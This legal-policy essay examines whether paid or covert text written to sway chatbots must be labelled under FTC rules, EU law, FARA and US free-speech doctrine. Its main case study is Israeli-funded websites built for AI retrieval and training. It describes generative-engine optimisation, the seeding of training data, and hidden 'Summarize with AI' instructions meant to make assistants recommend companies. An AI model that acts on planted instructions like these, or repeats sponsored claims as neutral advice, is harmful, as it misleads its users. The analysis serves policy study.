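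The EU may revise its rules through the proposed Digital Fairness Act. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by the European federation of consumer organisations (BEUC), cites a Commission review that estimated the harm from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. The review also found gaps in the law and uncertainty about how it applies online. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act imposes no duties yet.

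### When a crawler is the only reader

Companies have begun to commission web pages intended for machines. Maynard (2026), in *Yes, You Can Change AI's Opinion. Here's How*, promotes a "machine-layer brand briefing", a public page with sources meant to give crawlers a fuller account of a company. If no consumer reads such a page, it is unclear whom it could deceive.

The FTC has published no statement on GEO that settles the matter. Its page on the Endorsement Guides lists dozens of cases, speeches and guides, but none of their titles mentions GEO or text written for chatbots. A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 concerns AI companies that steer their own systems' answers, not people who write web pages. There appears to be no legal scholarship devoted to GEO. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, examines a related subject, advertisements inside chatbots. It considers the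 argument that these ads exploit users who confide in a chatbot, but objects that some people use chatbots only as search engines.

In *Position*, computer scientists Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system for the best office chair while a retailer is paying a GEO firm to get its chair into the answer. They call for disclosure in the answer because that is what the user reads. They do not examine whether current law already requires such disclosure.

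One argument is that paid text aimed at chatbots deceives consumers. On this view, the relevant consumer is the person who reads the chatbot's answer, and the web page is only a means of reaching that person. A company that pays for text so that chatbots will repeat it intends consumers to receive the claim, and a marketing agency's sales pitch could be evidence of that intention. Under its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC could then presume that the claim was material. Few users would discover the payment on their own. The US think tank FDD (2026) told the FTC that 60 percent of US adults read AI summaries in search engines, and that users click on the sources cited in a summary only 1 percent of the time.

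US law has long held companies responsible for deceiving customers through intermediaries. In 1922, under an earlier version of Section 5, the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against Winsted Hosiery, which labelled part-cotton underwear as wool. Many shopkeepers knew not to trust the labels, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for giving the shops the means to mislead them. By analogy, a company that writes false claims about a hotel for a chatbot to repeat may be responsible for misleading the chatbot's users, even though the chatbot itself cannot be deceived.

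The closest precedent for text aimed at a machine is *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology NV v Bert Peelaers, Visys NV*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2013. Two makers of sorting machines, BEST and Visys, were in dispute over metatags, words in a page's code that visitors don't normally see. Visys had filled its metatags with BEST's name and the names of BEST's machines. When a court official typed "Best Laser Sorter" into Google, the Visys site came up second, just below BEST's own.

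The Court held that metatags were advertising, rejecting the position of Visys and the European Commission. Mondaq's *ECJ Rules on Application of Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive* explains that the Court considered it irrelevant that metatags are invisible to users and addressed to a search engine. They were a way to get people to visit the site and take an interest in its products. The directive also defines misleading advertising by its effect on people "to whom it is addressed or whom it reaches", which could include a chatbot's user. After the judgment, the British law firm Osborne Clarke wondered whether the UK's advertising regulator might start ruling on metatags.

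One argument against applying FTC law to text aimed at models is that the chain from author to consumer is too long. The FTC must identify a representation, omission or practice that misleads someone. Sayyed (2026), commenting on the agency's July proposal, points out that the FTC needs outside evidence of what consumers understand when the meaning of an implied claim is not evident. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, similarly argues that liability ordinarily depends on a material representation, omission or promise. Both were defending AI companies, which at least deal with their users directly, while the author of a web page has told those users nothing. The chatbot also chooses the page, combines it with others and writes new sentences, whereas the shopkeepers in Winsted passed on the manufacturer's own label.

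GEO is closer to ordinary search engine optimisation than to paid search placement, so the FTC's position on paid search results gives only limited support for a rule on GEO. The FTC regards undisclosed paid results as deceptive because people expect impartial ranking. In those cases, the advertiser pays for placement in the search results. A GEO client pays a writer or an agency, and the chatbot's developer may know nothing about it. Companies similarly pay search optimisation specialists to improve their unpaid rankings, and the 2015 statement doesn't treat that as paid placement.

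A page in the company's own name, such as Maynard's brand briefing, would not normally be an endorsement, because only the company appears to be speaking. But if a chatbot repeats the company's claims as neutral advice, users are not told who made them.

The European precedent is also limited. The Court decided only that metatags can be advertising, not that the ones in the case were misleading, and the directive it applied mainly protects traders from one another. It also held that registering a domain name is not in itself advertising, because it doesn't ensure that consumers will ever become aware of the name. Someone who publishes a page in the hope that a future model will learn from it could make a similar argument.

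The first argument seems stronger for retrieval and the second for training. With retrieval, an investigator can ask a chatbot about hotels, record the page it cites and find out who paid for that page, but with training there is normally no cited page. Graf and colleagues found small lasting effects on brand preferences, but that finding would not help the FTC show that one hotel's blog posts were likely to mislead a chatbot's users.

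Most commercial cases would not require the FTC to choose between these arguments. A blog post on the open web can mislead the people who visit it, which is enough under the existing test even if its main audience is a crawler. Wen and colleagues describe GEO firms that distribute promotional posts on sites such as Reddit, where human readers would take them for ordinary users' opinions. Cases are harder when no person is supposed to see the text. According to Wen and colleagues, Microsoft has reported hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links that were designed to make assistants recommend particular companies. A regulator could find deception there only by looking at the assistant's behaviour or its answer.

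### A lawful label may still not reach the chatbot's user

The FTC judges a disclosure by what ordinary consumers notice and understand, so a blogger can comply even if the disclosure never reaches a chatbot's users. For example, a prominent "Paid advertisement" banner could be an image, which a crawler that copies only text would miss.

The fake-reviews rule requires a disclosure to be clear "in each medium through which it is received". A regulator might try to apply this to chatbot answers, but that would stretch the rule considerably, because its examples are electronic devices and face-to-face communication.

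If the eye clinic reposts the tennis player's praise, the FTC expects the clinic to disclose the relationship again, even if the original post had a clear label. But the clinic is the advertiser, and a chatbot developer with no tie to it has no material connection of its own to disclose. The player could therefore comply and the developer could owe nothing under the Guides, yet the chatbot's user could still read the praise without learning of the contract.

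Under the Guides, an endorser may leave an old post online after the product has changed, as long as the post's date is clear to viewers. A model trained on the post may likewise repeat the praise years later without the date.

### The law applied to the four cases

**(a) The hotel chain and the blogger.** US law probably covers this case. The payment is a material connection, the blog has human readers, and most of them would not expect the fee. The blogger should disclose the payment clearly, and the chain should check that this happens. If the blogger falsely claims to have stayed at the hotel, the post may also break the fake-reviews rule, which carries much more serious consequences. The EU and UK bans on undisclosed paid editorial content would probably also apply to the post if the blog counts as media, since the hotel is a trader promoting a service to consumers.

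**(b) The government-funded site that looks like a think tank.** The disguise closely resembles an example in the FTC's Endorsement Guides, in which a trampoline manufacturer sets up a review site under the name of an independent institute. The FTC calls that site deceptive. But the government is promoting its policies rather than a product, and the 2015 statement applies only to commercial speech. The FTC stated the same limit in 2023, when it said it could not act against people who buy fake followers out of vanity. The EU directive is likewise about businesses and consumers. A site that promoted the country's hotels or its national airline might be different, because that speech could be commercial. Otherwise, any duty to label the site has to come from elsewhere, such as FARA, the US law on agents of foreign governments.

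**(c) The Wikipedia volunteers.** These edits are outside advertising law because nobody pays the volunteers and they are not promoting a product. Under the Guides, even a customer who praises a new dog food online is not an endorser if the customer bought it and has no other tie to the manufacturer. The answer could change if a maker of plant-based meat paid the volunteers to add criticism of a fried-chicken chain. The FTC doesn't call a paid attack on a competitor an endorsement, but it can still treat one as deceptive under Section 5.

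**(d) The researcher's stories about well-behaved AIs.** The FTC's rules don't require a label on these stories that identifies the machine author or the intended effect on training. A researcher who gives away fiction to influence future models isn't selling anything, and a story about an honest robot isn't a customer's testimonial. If an AI company secretly paid for the stories to make its own assistant look trustworthy, they would be closer to advertising, especially if they named the assistant. Even then, the FTC would have to decide whether readers took the stories as evidence about a product. Under the Guides, an obviously fictional conversation between two shoppers about a detergent is not an endorsement.

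## What happened when labelled government sites were built for chatbots?

Advertising law does not cover a government promoting its policies, but a separate US law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, requires people who try to influence the American public for a foreign government to register and to label what they distribute. Since 2025, at least two US firms working for Israel have put FARA labels on websites that they seem to have written mainly for chatbots. This is the nearest thing yet to a trial of labelling, although it was not designed as an experiment and there is no unlabelled version of the sites for comparison.

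### What FARA requires

According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone in the United States must register if they act at the request or under the direction of a "foreign principal" and try to influence the American public on US policy or on a foreign government's interests. A foreign principal can be a government, political party, company or private person abroad. The agent must register within ten days of agreeing to do the work and before starting it, submit the contract, and file an update every six months.

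The agent must also put a "conspicuous statement" on informational materials, naming the agent and the foreign principal and telling readers that the Department of Justice in Washington has more information. The agent must file a copy with the department within 48 hours of sending the material out, and the department makes it public. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The law doesn't restrict the material's content, and the Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the labelling scheme in *Meese v. Keene* (1987).

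Under advertising law, the FTC would have to find a consumer whom a page was likely to mislead, but FARA's duty depends on the agent's client and purpose. A firm that tries to change what chatbots tell Americans is trying to influence Americans, even if none of them visits its site.

It is less clear where the label should go. The current regulations, which the department last amended in 2007, call for it at the beginning of printed material, broadcasts and films, but it is uncertain how they apply to an ordinary web page. Both of Israel's contractors put the label at the bottom of the page.

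### Clock Tower X

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign for most of its duration, registered his firm Clock Tower X as a foreign agent in September 2025. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a US think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, found the firm's $6 million contract in the FARA filings. Much of it was conventional. The firm would aim at least 80 percent of its content at Generation Z, reach 50 million impressions a month and place messages with Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. But the contract also called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

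Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it would draw on. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation did best. The team had created nine websites by April 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* later listed 11. Paxpoint covers Israel's efforts for peace, Allyvia covers the benefits of the alliance for Americans, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checking site. Every site has a footer stating that the material is "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel".

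Drop Site News' July 2026 investigation, *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, reports that most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month and concludes that their intended audience isn't human. Low traffic alone wouldn't prove that, since many websites fail to find readers, but together with the contract it is convincing.

The contract has grown from its original $6 million to $46.5 million, according to Drop Site. That total matches the sum of the original amount, a later $9 million that the Washington Examiner found in the filings, and $31.5 million in a June 2026 filing by Clock Tower X (2026), which lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October. Only part of this money paid for influencing chatbots. Axios reports that the firm was also sending text messages and buying online ads. The cost of the websites is not public, and the June filing lists every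 payment as "Digital Advertising".

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that it hadn't "uncovered" anything, since the firm had explicitly disclosed the sites and activities in its FARA filings. He also denied running a foreign influence campaign and said it was ethical to ensure AI systems had accurate information. The public record supports him on disclosure. The Department of Justice lists 16 filings of informational materials from Clock Tower X in July 2026 alone, most of them two days apart.

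It is less clear how much the campaign has affected training. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* took the "GPT framing" clause to mean creating new data for models to learn from. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, described the more modest aim of making the sites' information more likely to be retrieved when someone asks a question. Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija pod pritiskom* (2026), a Bosnian news report, adds that material from the sites has entered Common Crawl. That makes it available for training, though developers discard most of what Common Crawl holds. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Drop Site's investigation found that many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, had been trained on data from the sites. The investigation, which is also on the Quincy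 Institute's website, cites disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis of chatbot queries and training data and concluded that the campaign was working. However, training on a page doesn't necessarily change a model's answers, and a chatbot that cites one of the sites may have retrieved it without having been trained on it.

### The Drop Site test

Drop Site asked Perplexity whether strengthening military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. Drop Site then asked several chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini pointed out the site's connection with Israel, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

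The second result is the closest thing to direct evidence that a label can reach a chatbot's user. Three of the five products told the user what the label is supposed to disclose. But the question named the site, which makes a chatbot more likely to describe it. Someone asking about military cooperation has probably never heard of Allyvia and won't ask who runs it. A warning would be most useful in the answer to that person's question, but Perplexity's one-word reply was too short to include one.

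The three chatbots may have learned about Israel's role from news coverage rather than from the footer. By July, Axios and the Washington Examiner had named Paxpoint in articles about the campaign, which a chatbot could have found by searching the web. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to test a labelled site that no journalist had written about, then remove the label and test it again.

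### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a second contractor for the Israeli government produced a site very close to case (b), the government-funded site that looks like a think tank. The site, called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, published at least 100 unsigned reports in just over a week, according to Responsible Statecraft. Piro, an American advertising firm, made it for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The media company Havas was the intermediary, as it was for Clock Tower X.

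Piro's filed agreement doesn't mention AI. Its paperwork refers more generally to "communications activities intended to influence the US public" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm was putting accurate, sourced facts on the public record and countering misinformation.

The site's features and Piro's other business suggest that the site was written for AI. Its headlines are questions someone might type into a chatbot, such as "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?" In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media reports that the site has an llms.txt file, which makes its pages easier for language models to read. Piro also sells "AI Story Optimization", advertised as a way to shape what chatbots say about a brand. AI probably wrote most of the text too. The detection tool Pangram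 classified all three articles that 404 Media tested as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies, and another detector, GPTZero, flagged all 12 that Responsible Statecraft tested.

The Hanover Institute's *Which Antisemitic Narratives Are Gaining Search Attention?* (2026), a report that Piro filed with the Justice Department, tracks Google searches for 18 terms. It is fairly careful about its limits, noting that a search for "blood libel" may come from a student. The disclosure label appears below the conclusion, a question-and-answer section, a list of sources, links to related reports, a newsletter form and the site's menus. It states that Piro distributes the material on behalf of Havas Media Germany, which acts on behalf of LaPam. Slightly above the label, a description of the institute states that its reports "take no policy positions".

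The report also attaches a source to many of its statistics, such as "Hanover Institute search-attention tally". A chatbot that copied one of these figures with its source would therefore credit a neutral-sounding institute instead of the true source, which is named pages away.

Piro appears to have met the filing deadline. The department stamped this report as received at 6:13 pm on August 7, and another, the Hanover Institute's *Do AIPAC-Backed Members of Congress Vote Differently on Israel Aid?* (2026), 30 seconds later. Responsible Statecraft dates the site's first publications to August 6.

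On its "about" page, which 404 Media quotes, the institute argues that "accountability for the material is not anonymous", because the footer of every page and the Justice Department's public register name the registrant. It says it leaves out the researchers' names because findings should be judged on their sources and because the subject attracts harassment.

Fear of harassment is a reasonable basis for withholding a researcher's name, but it doesn't explain why the government's name comes last on the page or why the site looks like an independent think tank. The defence also works only if readers scroll to the bottom or search a government register, and someone reading a chatbot's answer has little reason to do either. The label doesn't mean the reports are false, though. Responsible Statecraft found one that contradicted Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, by calling foreign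 funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents.

### The register was more useful than the footer

Journalists learned most of what they know about the two campaigns from the filings. Responsible Statecraft found the "GPT framing" clause in Clock Tower X's contract. 404 Media used Piro's invoices to report that Havas had agreed to pay $900,000 in April and another $100,000 in June. The sites' footers include none of these details, but they connect each site with a registered agent, whose filings a suspicious visitor could look up.

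Even the filings show a campaign's purpose only if the agent describes it. FARA's contract form has a field for a full description of the "nature and method of performance". In June 2026 Clock Tower X entered "Monthly fee for services" there and described the campaign's goal as combating antisemitism. Someone who read only that filing, or only Piro's agreement, would not have known that chatbots were involved. FARA's label likewise discloses who is behind a text but not that it was written to influence AI.

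The label did little for people who read the claims in a chatbot's answer. A chatbot may take a single sentence or statistic from a page without the label, and software that prepares text for training often strips footers. Some users of some chatbots did see the disclosure, at least when they asked about a site by name. There is no evidence that it reached anyone through a model's training.

These cases also involve firms that chose to comply. FARA applies to people who act within the United States, so the operators of the pro-Russian Pravda network may have no duty to label anything if they work entirely from abroad. Disclosure hasn't ended the practice either. In September 2026, *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported on another website that appeared to be designed for chatbots.

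### How often chatbots use the sites

Several news organisations have tested whether chatbots rely on the two contractors' sites, with conflicting results. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in answers to neutral questions in Politico's tests. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* describes similar tests in which neither chatbot did.

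| Who tested | Whose sites | Chatbots that cited them | Chatbots that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Clock Tower X | None | ChatGPT |
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | None | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Drop Site News | Clock Tower X | Perplexity, Copilot | Not stated |
| Politico, according to Politis | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Not stated |
| Novara Media | Hanover Institute | None | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |

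The results don't necessarily contradict one another, because chatbots' answers vary from day to day and the reporters asked different questions. The reporters also asked too few questions to estimate how often chatbots cite the sites. If chatbots cited them in 45 percent of answers, a reporter who asked five unrelated questions would still see no citations about one time in 20. A single citation shows only that the rate is above zero. All of these tests were much smaller than the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review audit of the Pravda network. Parscale's team told Axios that the project was succeeding but wouldn't release its data.

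### The proposed rule on digital labels

A draft Justice Department rule (Federal Register, 2025) would move the label to where more people would see it. By default, the label would go at the beginning of the material, in type that is easy to read. It would have to name the foreign principal's country, which would help readers identify the country behind a chain of companies like the one in Hanover's footer. On a website that the agent controls, the label would have to appear on the home page, the "about" page and every post, with a link to the agent's filings.

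This would be a clear improvement for human readers, but the draft has gaps. It refers to the default rule that the label comes first when it covers posts on other people's websites, but not when it covers the agent's own website, so an agent might argue that a legible footer on each post there is enough. It would also require the label in an author's byline, which would have no effect on unsigned reports like Hanover's. If a website has too little space for the full statement, the agent would have to post it as an image, which a text-only crawler would miss.

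The department has not yet adopted the rule. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department said it was considering a final version with "many, but not all, of" the proposals, including clarity on labelling digital media, but gave no target date. The department also plans to widen some exemptions and reduce the burden on registrants, so the labelling provisions may change. Enforcement is uncertain too, because in 2025 then Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a directive that many lawyers read as limiting criminal cases under FARA.

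### The same sites under European law

The European Union's regulation on political advertising (2024/900), which has applied in full since October 2025, requires more information than FARA but covers fewer subjects. It applies to paid messages from political actors, such as parties, candidates and members of EU governments. A foreign government isn't on that list, so its message would count only if it was both designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative or regulatory process in the EU. A general Paxpoint article about coexistence would probably fall outside the rules, as would a page urging Americans to support military aid. A paid page for European readers that argued against a pending EU vote on trade with Israel would probably be covered, wherever its publisher was based. It would need a label that identified it as a political advertisement, named the sponsor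 and whoever ultimately controlled the sponsor, and specified the vote. A linked notice would have to give the amount paid and the source of the money, in machine-readable form where technically possible. In the three months before an EU election or referendum, the regulation bars advertising firms from selling political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU.

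## Would free-speech law allow a compulsory label?

FARA and the EU regulation apply to limited groups of speakers. A compulsory label for all text written to influence AI training would also apply to essayists, Wikipedia volunteers and other people who publish their opinions online. In the United States, such a law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts apply it to compelled statements as well as bans, because forcing writers to add a sentence takes away some of their control over the text.

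The result usually depends on which test a court chooses. The test for factual disclosures in advertising can be very lenient. Other rules on commercial speech normally face intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to directly advance a substantial government interest. Rules that compel statements in political or other fully protected speech normally have to be narrowly tailored to a very important interest, and few survive.

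### Disclosures in advertising

The lenient test comes from a case about a newspaper advertisement in which an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer, offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe litigation costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Ohio's reprimand for this omission. It reasoned that many people don't know the difference between fees and costs, and that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service. Under this test, a state may require such a disclosure if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

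The Court limited this test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence. The centres won on both notices, by five votes to four. *The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019) explains that other courts had asked only whether a required statement was true, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to the first notice because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. The second notice failed because California had not shown a need for it, and because its length and the number of languages required could drown out a centre's own message.

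Fowler points out in *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures* that it is unsettled how far the lenient test now extends. A recent ruling on climate reports suggests where its limits may be. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states allowed California to make large companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and to publish reports on climate risk, which it thought would force companies to make subjective judgements on a contested political subject. The November 2026 decision is preliminary, but it is encouraging for a label that makes a company disclose its own payments. The court also refused to assume that companies were misleading people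 about the climate, because California's evidence did not show it.

### Compelled statements outside advertising

North Carolina had better evidence of a problem when it regulated charity fundraisers. A study had found that the state's largest professional fundraisers kept well over half of what they collected. The state therefore required fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of the previous year's collections had gone to charities. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988). It held that compelling a speaker to state a fact burdens protected speech, just as compelling an opinion does. For example, a law could not make everyone who supports a government project begin each speech with the average cost overruns of similar projects. The Court also held that speakers do not lose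 their free-speech rights because they are paid.

In the same opinion, the Court favoured two less intrusive kinds of disclosure. The state could publish the financial reports that fundraisers already had to file, much as the Justice Department publishes FARA filings. In a footnote, the Court said a state could also require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. Justice Antonin Scalia refused to join the footnote because he thought a state could punish particular deceptions but not impose a general duty of disclosure on speakers who had misled nobody.

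In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the leading case on anonymity, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the estate of Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for leaving her name and address off leaflets opposing a school tax. She had handed out the leaflets at a public meeting in 1988, some under her name and others signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and a school official who supported the tax complained. Ohio argued that names helped voters judge leaflets, but the Court thought that the name of a private citizen unknown to the reader added little. Ohio already had laws against fraud and libel, and the disclosure law applied even to leaflets that were entirely true.

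### Disclosing a sponsor

The Court has been more willing to accept sponsorship disclosures in elections. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it on television during the 2008 primaries. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* ended limits on corporate election spending, but eight of the nine justices also upheld rules that made sponsors identify themselves in such advertisements and report large expenditures. The government had to show only that the disclosure was substantially related to an important interest, and the Court accepted the public's interest in knowing who was speaking about a candidate shortly before an election.

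For foreign sponsors, the nearest precedent is the US Supreme Court's *Meese v. Keene* (1987), though it is narrower than it appears. In the early 1980s, the Justice Department reviewed five Canadian films and classified three, on acid rain and nuclear war, as "political propaganda" under FARA. At the time, the law required a label stating that the distributor was a registered foreign agent and that the US government had not approved the material, according to *Political Propaganda*, a legal article about the dispute. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show the films without appearing to spread propaganda.

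Keene lost by five votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the statute used "propaganda" as a neutral term for material with a political message, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas*. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Meese v. Keene* interprets the decision as holding that the law enhanced free expression. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that only the name Congress had given the films was at issue, not the label and registration duties. The decision therefore supports labels for foreign agents without settling exactly what a government may make them disclose.

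### Rulings on platforms and AI-made content

California has recently lost several cases over newer disclosure rules. One 2022 law, AB 587, required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the state on how they moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, an appeals panel blocked the reporting provisions in an opinion by Judge Milan D. Smith (2024). Goldman explains in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the panel did not accept that the reports were commercial speech, because a company's opinion of what counts as disinformation doesn't become commercial just by appearing in a policy. The panel applied strict scrutiny and found the law too broad.

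The case ended in a settlement in February 2025. According to California Insider's *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute*, the settlement declared that the main reporting provisions violated the First Amendment. Some provisions survived, but Goldman (2025) doubts that the state will want to enforce them, in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*.

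*Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) concerned a law closer to a rule on AI authorship. Christopher Kohls had made a satirical video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI-made or altered media about candidates, and allowed satire only with a prominent statement that it had been manipulated. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He found that it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker" (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also considered it too broad because it applied even to deepfakes that the Constitution protects.

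Earlier that month, Mendez had ruled against AB 2655, a companion law that required platforms to remove or label some election deepfakes. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from much liability for their users' posts. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed briefs on AB 2655 in January and March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers. There seems to be no ruling on the appeal yet. In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana also ruled for a political committee accused of breaking that state's deepfake law, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

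Some recent rulings have gone against disclosure, but a district court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they use to train their models. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defence of the law. However, the law covers what companies say about their own products, which is easier to regulate than what an essayist says about an essay.

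### Three possible labels

**"Paid for by X"** is the safest of the three. On the hotel chain's blog post, it would be a short factual disclosure that prevents deception, so it is probably constitutional under *Zauderer*. On a foreign government's site, the long history of FARA labels and *Meese* both support it. Domestic political writing outside elections is the doubtful case. If a foundation pays for essays on farm animals, the payment doesn't make them advertisements, and courts would probably apply a stricter test under *Riley*. The *Riley* footnote on professional status suggests that a brief statement of payment might still pass, but the Court did not have to decide that question.

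A "Written by a machine" label sounds equally factual, but it is harder to justify as a general rule. Kohls's video might have fooled someone into thinking that Harris had spoken the words. A machine-written story about a kindly robot doesn't mislead readers in that way, so the state would need another reason to require the label. It would also have to decide how much human editing makes a text no longer machine-written. Invented testimonials are already illegal, but for political essays and fiction, a court would probably ask why the public needs to know which tool the writer used.

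**"Written to influence AI models"** is the label most open to a First Amendment challenge. *McIntyre* is an unusually close precedent because Ohio's law also depended on purpose, applying to publications "designed to" influence voters. The Court treated that definition as content-based and applied stricter scrutiny. A law on text designed to influence AI models would invite the same treatment. It would also cover unpaid opinion, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Writers would have to declare a motive rather than an external fact such as a payment, and many people would take that as an admission of manipulation. The government could reply that the phrase is neutral, as Stevens said of "propaganda".

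A court could also strike down a labeling law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it lets officials decide case by case whom to punish. Cowen, who openly writes for AIs, would need a label, but it is unclear whether Goedecke, who only welcomes them as readers, would. The rule would be easiest to enforce against writers who are open about their purpose, because a marketer with the same purpose as Cowen could keep quiet about it.

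Even in *Zauderer*, the Court criticised Ohio for never specifying what the lawyer had to disclose. It upheld his reprimand, but warned that disbarring him under such unclear rules could have violated due process. A rule that depends on the writer's purpose is not necessarily too vague, though. FARA uses a purpose test, and judges often infer intent from documents. The "GPT framing" clause in Clock Tower X's contract, for example, is good evidence of purpose. Purpose is hardest to establish for an individual who has no contract, no client and several reasons for writing.

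The government would also have to prove that the label addresses a real problem. It could point to experiments on retrieval, but nobody has shown that a volunteer's or blogger's text changes a commercial chatbot through training. After the climate ruling, a state that assumed such an effect could have trouble defending the label in court.

### Who needs anonymity?

*McIntyre* lists reasons for anonymity, including fear of retaliation or social ostracism and a wish for privacy. These reasons are especially strong for political dissidents. If a Chinese exile writes so that future models learn an alternative to state-scripted news, a rule requiring the exile's name could endanger relatives still in China. Most people face smaller risks, but an employee who criticises an industry online may reasonably fear losing their job.

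Concealed sponsors have a weaker claim to anonymity. The Hanover Institute's concern about harassment applies to its researchers, not to the Israeli government, and a hotel chain that secretly buys praise has even less reason to hide. Dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), Scalia noted that every state except California had some version of Ohio's law, and thought that people lie less when they have to sign their names. That argument is strongest when the hidden sponsor has money and a motive to mislead.

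A law can largely separate these two groups by requiring the sponsor's name but not the writer's. But some sponsors are vulnerable too, such as an exile who pays for a small website. *Citizens United* left room for exemptions where disclosure would probably expose a group's members to threats, harassment or reprisals, and a label law would need a similar exemption. The exemption would have to be available before publication, because winning a lawsuit afterwards does little to help someone whose name is already online.

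### Three ways to narrow the rule

Legislators could require the label only on paid text, only on coordinated bulk publication, or on everything except signed personal writing. In the table, "signed personal writing" means unpaid text that a person writes and signs with a real name.

| Rule | (a) Hotel's paid blogger | (b) Government's think-tank site | (c) Wikipedia volunteers | (d) Researcher's AI stories |
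|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only | Covered | Covered | Drops out | Drops out if nobody paid for the stories |
| Coordinated bulk publication only | Drops out if the chain buys one post | Covered | Drops out unless the threshold is low | Covered |
| Safe harbour for signed personal writing | Covered | Covered | Drops out only for volunteers who use real names | Covered |

The payment rule has the best chance in court because it exempts most unpaid opinion and depends on a fact writers can check. A minimum amount, or an exemption for grants that leave the writer in control, would exclude most projects funded by small grants like Silverbook's.

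Legislators would still have to decide whether the rule should depend on a purpose of influencing AI. A rule covering only paid text meant for AI would require regulators to prove that purpose, though contracts and sales pitches would often help. Covering all paid text would remove that requirement but extend the rule to every commissioned policy essay, including those that nobody expected a chatbot to read. For political writing, the narrower rule seems easier to defend. For commercial text, regulators don't need to prove an AI purpose, because undisclosed payment can already be deceptive.

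A bulk-publication rule fits the evidence on training better, since one post is unlikely to have much effect. It also wouldn't cover people like McIntyre, who acted almost alone. However, volume isn't deceptive in itself. News agencies publish coordinated text in bulk every day, and advocacy groups have a constitutional right to organise. Among the four cases, the rule would oddly require a label on thousands of harmless robot stories but not on the hotel's single paid post. Whether it covered the 125 Wikipedia edits would depend on a threshold that legislators would have to choose without much evidence.

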